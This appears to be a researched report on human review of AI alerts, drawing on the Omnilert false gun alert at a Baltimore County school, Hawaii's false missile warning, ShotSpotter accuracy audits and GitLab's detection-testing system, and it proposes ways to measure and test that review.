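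US law is no clearer. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Its examples are the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. These examples concern weapons and the orders sent to them, not the warnings sent up the chain of command. Congress did not say that a false warning also undermines the safeguards, though a lawyer could argue that it does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, rather than over warnings.

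Even the broader promise doesn't define what the human has to do, so an officer who only reads out a computer's conclusion counts as being in the loop. A useful commitment would require an officer to compare data from at least two sensors before a warning reached the president.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with friends for a lift home from football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Software called Omnilert, which searches the schools' camera footage for guns, flagged a bag of Doritos tortilla chips in his hand.

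The company's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, a joint statement with the county police, gives all the times below except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
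| 7:04 | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatched officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived |

The district had a reason to claim a quick cancellation, but the students suing it also say that officials cancelled the alert within two minutes. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the police search, which is almost certainly wrong.

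Accounts differ on what the police did to each teenager. Allen said that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The complaint alleges that the police handcuffed and searched all four teenagers, while CBS News writes that they detained all four and searched one.

The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* describes an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. It reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal, who was one of them, opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told them that she noticed the text only after police had cleared the school grounds.

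A lawyer for the students gives a harsher version in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, saying that the principal overrode the cancellation. The principal's own account is obviously self-serving, but it fits the display fault that investigators found. No court has decided the matter yet. In either case, calling the reviewers before involving the police would probably have prevented the search.

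The alert also lost information as people passed it on. The principal sent the school's officer a screenshot, which would not update if the alert was cancelled. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary of reporting by Ars Technica, adds that her message said the object "might not" be a weapon. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which included neither her doubt nor the cancellation.

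The district had sent the principal the alert "for awareness", with the power to validate or cancel it reserved for the safety office. This was a weak arrangement. A head teacher who receives a picture of an apparent gunman outside her own school will want to do something about it, and her instructions gave her nothing to do. The software had also rated the chance of a gun at 90 per cent, according to the complaint. Yet fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police, as Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports from the investigation. (Some of the others involved replica weapons, so not all of them were plain mistakes.)

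### Reviews, changes and the Parkville alarm

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, a finding Allen's grandfather disputes. Investigators recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It had told investigators that administrators received training before the system went live, but it could not produce attendance records.

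Sending an alert to fewer people should make it less likely that someone misses its cancellation. If each person has a 95 per cent chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that at least one recipient misses it is 54 per cent with 15 recipients and 23 per cent with five. But a shorter list doesn't stop a recipient from forwarding a screenshot. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* cites a related finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

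On 7 November, 18 days after the Kenwood alarm, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. They searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Staff moved students to a supervised area in the meantime, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*. It isn't clear whether the district's reviewers had confirmed this alert. If they had, or if they couldn't tell what the object was, moving the students was a sensible, reversible step, and the case provides no evidence about cancellations.

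The four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. They want the court to stop the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. The district still uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). Omnilert has apologized to the students and says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

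### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill." No sensor had reported a missile. The state's emergency management agency was running an unannounced exercise, and an officer on duty sent a live warning. The US Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that the exercise recording contained both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". The officer said that he had heard only the second phrase and believed the attack was real. When the software prompted him to confirm the alert, he clicked yes.

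The agency confirmed with US Pacific Command within about three minutes that there was no missile. It cancelled the warning a few minutes later, which stopped the system from sending more copies but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency announced the mistake on social media at 8:20. It had no prepared text for a correction and did not send one to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning and well after a missile from North Korea would have landed.

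In Hawaii, nearly all the delay came after the agency knew the warning was false. At Kenwood, the cancellation went out quickly, but it arrived as just another text message beside a vivid picture of a supposed gun. Hawaii's agency later required two people to send a warning and prepared a correction in advance. The prepared correction would have done more to shorten this false warning, since two people can both mistake the same exercise recording for a real alert.

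### Rules for cancellation messages

A cancellation has to reach everyone who might still act on the alert, including people the sender doesn't know about.

1. Send it by the same channel as the alert, and make it at least as prominent. Hawaii's warning appeared on every phone, so a post on social media could not correct it for everyone.
2. Mark the alert itself. The principal opened the Kenwood alert after the reviewers had cancelled it. If the system had put "CANCELLED 7:06 p.m." across the picture and video, enlarging them would not have hidden the result, and her screenshot would have carried it to the police.
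3. Make whoever forwards an alert responsible for forwarding its cancellation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil-rights group that represents the students, also recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system.
4. Check the alert's status before sending anyone. The same group wants dispatchers to do this and to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. If the check takes 20 seconds, it is a small delay beside the six minutes between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival.
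5. Get an acknowledgement from those who can order a response, and telephone any who don't reply. Fifteen calls would take too long, which is another reason for a short list.
6. Write the text beforehand, with blanks for the details.

For Kenwood, the message could have read: "CANCELLED 7:06 p.m. Gun alert of 7:04 p.m., Kenwood High School. Object is a bag of chips. Do not send police; recall any already sent. If you passed the alert on, tell that person now." Including the finding with the instructions lets a reader looking at the picture see why the reviewers rejected the alert.

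Omnilert's rule that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled is right for the image that was reviewed, but reviewers can be wrong, and someone with a gun may arrive five minutes later. A witness who sees a person with a gun should call the police at once and describe what they saw, as a new report. Someone who only disagrees with the reviewers about the same image should have to check with them before acting. An attacker could also send a false cancellation to stop a response, so the system has to verify the sender of every cancellation. If a reviewer couldn't identify the object, the message should give that as the result and leave the alert open.

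## Testing whether the checking works

The reviewers of the Kenwood alert reached the right answer within two minutes, but armed police still came. A test of the reviewers' judgement alone would have counted this as a success. An organisation therefore has to measure several things separately to know whether its checking works. Most of these measurements require cases where somebody already knows the right answer.

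### Five measures of the human step

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats wrongly dismissed | Dismissed threats divided by all real threats that reached the checker | Nobody hears about most dismissed threats |
| False alarms wrongly confirmed | Confirmed false alarms divided by all false alarms that reached the checker | A checker who dismisses everything gets a perfect score |
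| Time to a conclusion | Time from the alert's arrival to the recorded verdict | An average hides the few cases that took far too long |
| Conclusions that reach the responders | People who acknowledged the result in time, divided by everyone who received the alert | A sent message may go unread |
| Overrules that were right | Correct reversals of the machine divided by all reversals | A checker can score well by reversing only the obvious mistakes |

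A reviewer whose reversals are mostly correct can still be checking poorly. Suppose software labels 100 sounds as gunfire, and 60 of them are. A reviewer reverses ten labels and is right about eight. The reviewer has still let through 32 of the 40 false alarms and dismissed two real shootings. Of the 90 sounds the reviewer confirmed, 64 per cent are gunfire, only slightly more than the 60 per cent before review.

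### Inserting alerts with known answers

The most direct way to get these numbers is to put prepared cases into the checker's normal queue. For a gunshot reviewer, these could be recordings of shots at a firing range and of fireworks set off for the purpose. The set needs both attacks and false alarms, because a checker who knows that every test is an attack can pass by confirming everything.

A perfect score on a small test proves little. If a checker wrongly dismisses a share p of real threats, the chance of no mistakes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

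p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Real threats inserted, all recognized | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single mistake in 60 tests raises the limit from about 5 to about 8 per cent. Inserted false alarms don't count towards the 60, because they measure how often checkers confirm false alerts rather than how often they dismiss real ones.

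A team that gets one inserted attack a week needs 14 months to reach 60. If eight analysts split the 60, each gets seven or eight, and an analyst who catches all of them could still be missing about a third of attacks in general. There will therefore be enough results to judge the team long before there are enough to judge any one analyst.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real cases. Testing someone with sixty copies of one clear picture of a rifle provides little more information than testing them with it once. Inserting too many attacks can make the measured miss rate too low, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

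### Announced tests and blind tests

Checkers who know a test is coming pay more attention, expect a target and may have extra colleagues on shift. An announced test therefore shows whether they can reach the right answer, but it probably overstates how often they do so at four in the morning after 50 false alarms.

Blind tests are more realistic but also more dangerous, as the simulated attack on NORAD's live displays in 1979 showed. A few rules reduce the danger:

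1. Give every test case a machine-readable marker that the checker's screen hides. The software that passes conclusions to responders reads the marker and blocks the message.
2. Put a second barrier after the checker, such as a test controller who knows the schedule and can telephone the dispatcher.
3. Tell the checker the answer as soon as the verdict is on record.
4. Stop inserting cases during a real emergency.
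5. Match test cases narrowly, so that the software never discards a real alert as a test.

Hiding the marker conflicts with the earlier advice that nobody should have to guess whether an alert is live. It is acceptable for gunshot reviewers because two barriers keep a verdict on a test alert from sending out a police car. In missile warning, a failure of both barriers could do far more harm, so those crews should train on separate equipment and know that they are in an exercise. They still don't have to be told whether the scenario contains an attack.

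### What gunshot audits have counted

Gunshot detection has the most public evidence about human checking, because a reviewer listens to each suspected gunshot before police respond. The largest body of data is on SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system. The company reports that it sent police 200,876 alerts in 2025 (SoundThinking, 2026).

Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter's reviewers had confirmed as probable gunshots. The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, found that 4,556 of them led to a report of a probable gun crime. That is 9.1 per cent of all alerts, or 10.9 per cent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The police closed 29,480 under a code for "other police service", which doesn't show whether the officers thought anyone had fired a gun.

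The other 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. The dispatch system had marked 8,379 alerts as duplicates, and the inspectors included these in their count. Because the two numbers are so close, many of the missing outcomes may belong to duplicates. That would make 10.9 per cent the fairer figure, but this is a guess.

New York's police sort alerts more usefully. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives these results for June 2023:

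| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed: no evidence either way | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they didn't confirm, or twice that if two officers went to each. In the other months the auditors sampled, officers confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts each month.

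### Why "no evidence" is not "no gunshot"

The New York City Comptroller's auditors found that 87 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts were not confirmed shootings, but police had positively ruled out a shooting in just 5 per cent. CBS News treated all the unconfirmed alerts as false, reporting false alarms "87% of the time". Brad Lander, the Comptroller, later did the same in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), where he describes police going out to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 per cent of the time.

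In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) called the findings "gravely flawed and misinformed" and listed reasons why police may find nothing after real gunfire. Revolvers keep their spent casings, casings from a shot fired in a car may stay in the car, and some shooters pick them up. A bullet may hit nobody, a wounded person may leave, and witnesses may refuse to talk. At night, officers often can't access privately owned cameras. The company also supplied recordings of what it called obvious gunfire from alerts that police had left unconfirmed. These recordings could prove that some unconfirmed alerts are true, but not how many, because the company chose the examples.

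The estimated share of true alerts depends on how often police find evidence after a real shooting. If they find it half the time, the 122 confirmed cases imply 244 shootings, and 26 per cent of the alerts were true. If they find it one time in five, 65 per cent were true. The New York data are consistent with any share from about 13 to 95 per cent.

Even the lower figure is slightly uncertain, because the auditors accepted an emergency call to 911 as confirmation, and a neighbour and the microphone can both mistake the same firework for a shot. Of the 122 confirmed incidents, 89 had a 911 call.

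Police could narrow this range by sending officers to the scenes of shootings that a camera recorded, without showing them the video, and counting how often they find casings. Neither audit includes this measurement.

### The company's accuracy figure

SoundThinking has long advertised 97 per cent accuracy. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which the company commissioned, puts accuracy in 2022 at 97.63 per cent, with false alarms making up 0.36 per cent of published alerts. Both figures are based only on errors that police clients reported and the company then accepted, and officers who find an empty street usually don't know whether the alert was wrong.

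The consultants tested whether clients who seldom report errors distort the result, and found a difference of less than one percentage point. But this test only compares clients with one another, so it can't reveal errors that none of them could recognize. New York's police called 5 per cent of alerts unfounded in June 2023, which is 14 times the audit's false-alarm share, though that figure covers only one city and one month.

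New York's contract has a related flaw. It requires a score of at least 90 per cent on this formula:

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms count as published alerts, so they raise the score. In February 2022 the company published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 105/135, or 78 per cent. If its reviewers had also published alerts for 165 firecrackers, the score would have been 270/300, the required 90 per cent. The company may never have done this, but a buyer shouldn't base payment on a formula that rewards it.

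### What is known about the reviewers

The audits measured the whole system, including the microphones, the software, the reviewers and the police search, so they provide only a little evidence about the reviewers themselves.

The clearest evidence concerns speed. In June 2023, New York's police received alerts an average of 43 seconds after the sound, within the company's 60-second target. The 43 seconds include both the software's processing and the human review.

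Wrongly dismissed shootings are harder to count. Manhattan had 57 in 2022, against 1,518 published alerts, but the 57 include automatic dismissals as well as those by reviewers. If every published alert was true, software and reviewers together dismissed about 4 per cent of the shootings that the sensors picked up. If only 20 per cent were true, which was the confirmed share for the whole city that July, they dismissed about 16 per cent. Both figures leave out dismissed shootings that nobody else reported.

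The Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* reports a 2021 company estimate that reviewers reverse the software's classification 10 per cent of the time. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those reversals are correct. The 19-page manual for reviewers, also obtained by the Associated Press, instructs them to consider whether the sound pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether they are 100 per cent certain of gunfire. SoundThinking replied that the human role is a positive check on the algorithm. It may well be, but how certain reviewers feel after listening for less than a minute does not measure their accuracy. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, calls the combined method of software and examiners untested.

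Adding test recordings to the reviewers' queue could settle much of this with little extra work. Three thousand clips of real gunfire would equal 1.5 per cent of the alerts published in 2025, and if the reviewers identified every clip correctly, that would suggest a miss rate of no more than about 0.1 per cent. A similar number of fireworks clips would show how many false alarms the reviewers let through.

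More recent evidence has the same problem. In Ramjee and Wong (2026), *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, police recovered a firearm after 13.63 per cent of 5,853 alerts, but made an arrest after only two. So few arrests from 798 recoveries is odd, and the study is still under peer review. In *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*, Tuccille (2026) quotes a new report's claim that false-positive rates "consistently exceed 80 percent in major cities", a figure that apparently counts unconfirmed alerts as false.

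New York's police renewed their contracts, according to SoundThinking (2026), while Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter and is revising a plan to test gunshot detectors, as CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports. San Jose appears to be the only city that requires its police to publish accuracy data, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*.

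### A weekly test of a whole alert chain

Even good reviewers can't check an alert that never reaches them. In Roanoke, installers put 30 of 41 gunshot detectors in the wrong places, partly because someone typed "Grange Ave." instead of "Orange Ave." In a computer network, a change in log format can silently disable a detection rule, and a rule that rarely triggers an alert may stay broken for months before anyone notices.

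The software company GitLab built a system to catch such failures, called WATCH (Weekly Attack Testing for Continuous Health). Baltman, in *Build an automated detection testing framework with GitLab CI/CD and Duo* (April 2026), describes how it works:

1. Each week, the system assigns its tests to random times, so that nobody can recognize them by the clock.
2. Before a test runs, it registers the alerts it expects with the software that routes alerts to people.
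3. It carries out a real but harmless attack on a staging system, a copy of the service used for testing. It might reset an administrator's password, for example.
4. The normal detection rules process the resulting logs.
5. The routing software compares each incoming alert with the registered tests by time, by user or network address, and by detection rule. If all three match, it keeps the alert away from the incident response team.
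6. The system checks that every expected alert arrived, and notifies the engineers if one didn't.

A simpler method is to feed old attack logs into the detection software, but that skips the step where logs travel from their source, which Baltman considers one of the most error-prone. WATCH covers that step, but it runs in a staging system, so it could miss a fault that exists only in the live one. Baltman does not say how many broken rules WATCH has found.

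WATCH tests whether alerts arrive. Step 5 removes the test alerts before any analyst sees them, so a team could pass every week and still dismiss half of its real intrusions. Other published procedures also don't test the analyst's judgement. GitLab's *Atomic Testing* guide has testers tell the response team which attack they will run and on which machine, "so that an incident isn't raised". In the manual process Datadog describes, testers close the alert once they see it arrive.

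GitLab could extend WATCH by letting two randomly chosen test alerts a week through to the analysts and blocking any action that follows. That would produce 60 judged cases in about seven months.

### Fail-safe reviews of nuclear warning systems

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for AI-informed "fail-safe reviews" in every country with nuclear weapons. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews examine how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The organization argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology.

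It also points out that AI can affect a warning without being part of the command system, for example through intelligence analysis or cyber operations. A review would therefore have to start by finding out where AI is in use. For missile warning, the three assumptions then suggest fairly specific work:

- To see whether the system behaves as designed, reviewers can inspect the engineers' replay tests from the latest update and add simulated attacks of their own.
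- To see whether human judgement is still central, they can give crews a wrong AI assessment in an exercise and count how often they notice. They should also measure how much time the crews have left once the assessment arrives.
- To see whether testing is adequate, they can compare the number and variety of test cases with the error rate that officials claim. Sixty flawless exercises can't support a claim of 99.9 per cent.

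Commercial AI models now change every few months, so a review every five years would mostly cover software no longer in use. Secrecy is a harder problem, because an adversary could learn from detailed results which attacks the system misses. Governments could still publish how many tests they ran, who ran them and whether the reviewers were independent.

### What an assessor should ask for

1. Separate counts of wrongly dismissed threats and wrongly confirmed false alarms, with the number of test cases behind each.
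2. An explanation of how somebody established the right answer, with "unconfirmed" kept apart from "false".
3. Results from blind tests on ordinary shifts, including nights, separate from announced exercises.
4. The number of times checkers overruled the machine, and how many of those decisions were right.
5. The slowest times to a conclusion as well as the average.
6. Records showing that cancellations reached everyone who had received the alert.
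7. The date of the last end-to-end test from the sensor to the responder, and a list of what has changed since.
8. The contract's performance formula, with a calculation of what happens to the score if false alarms double.
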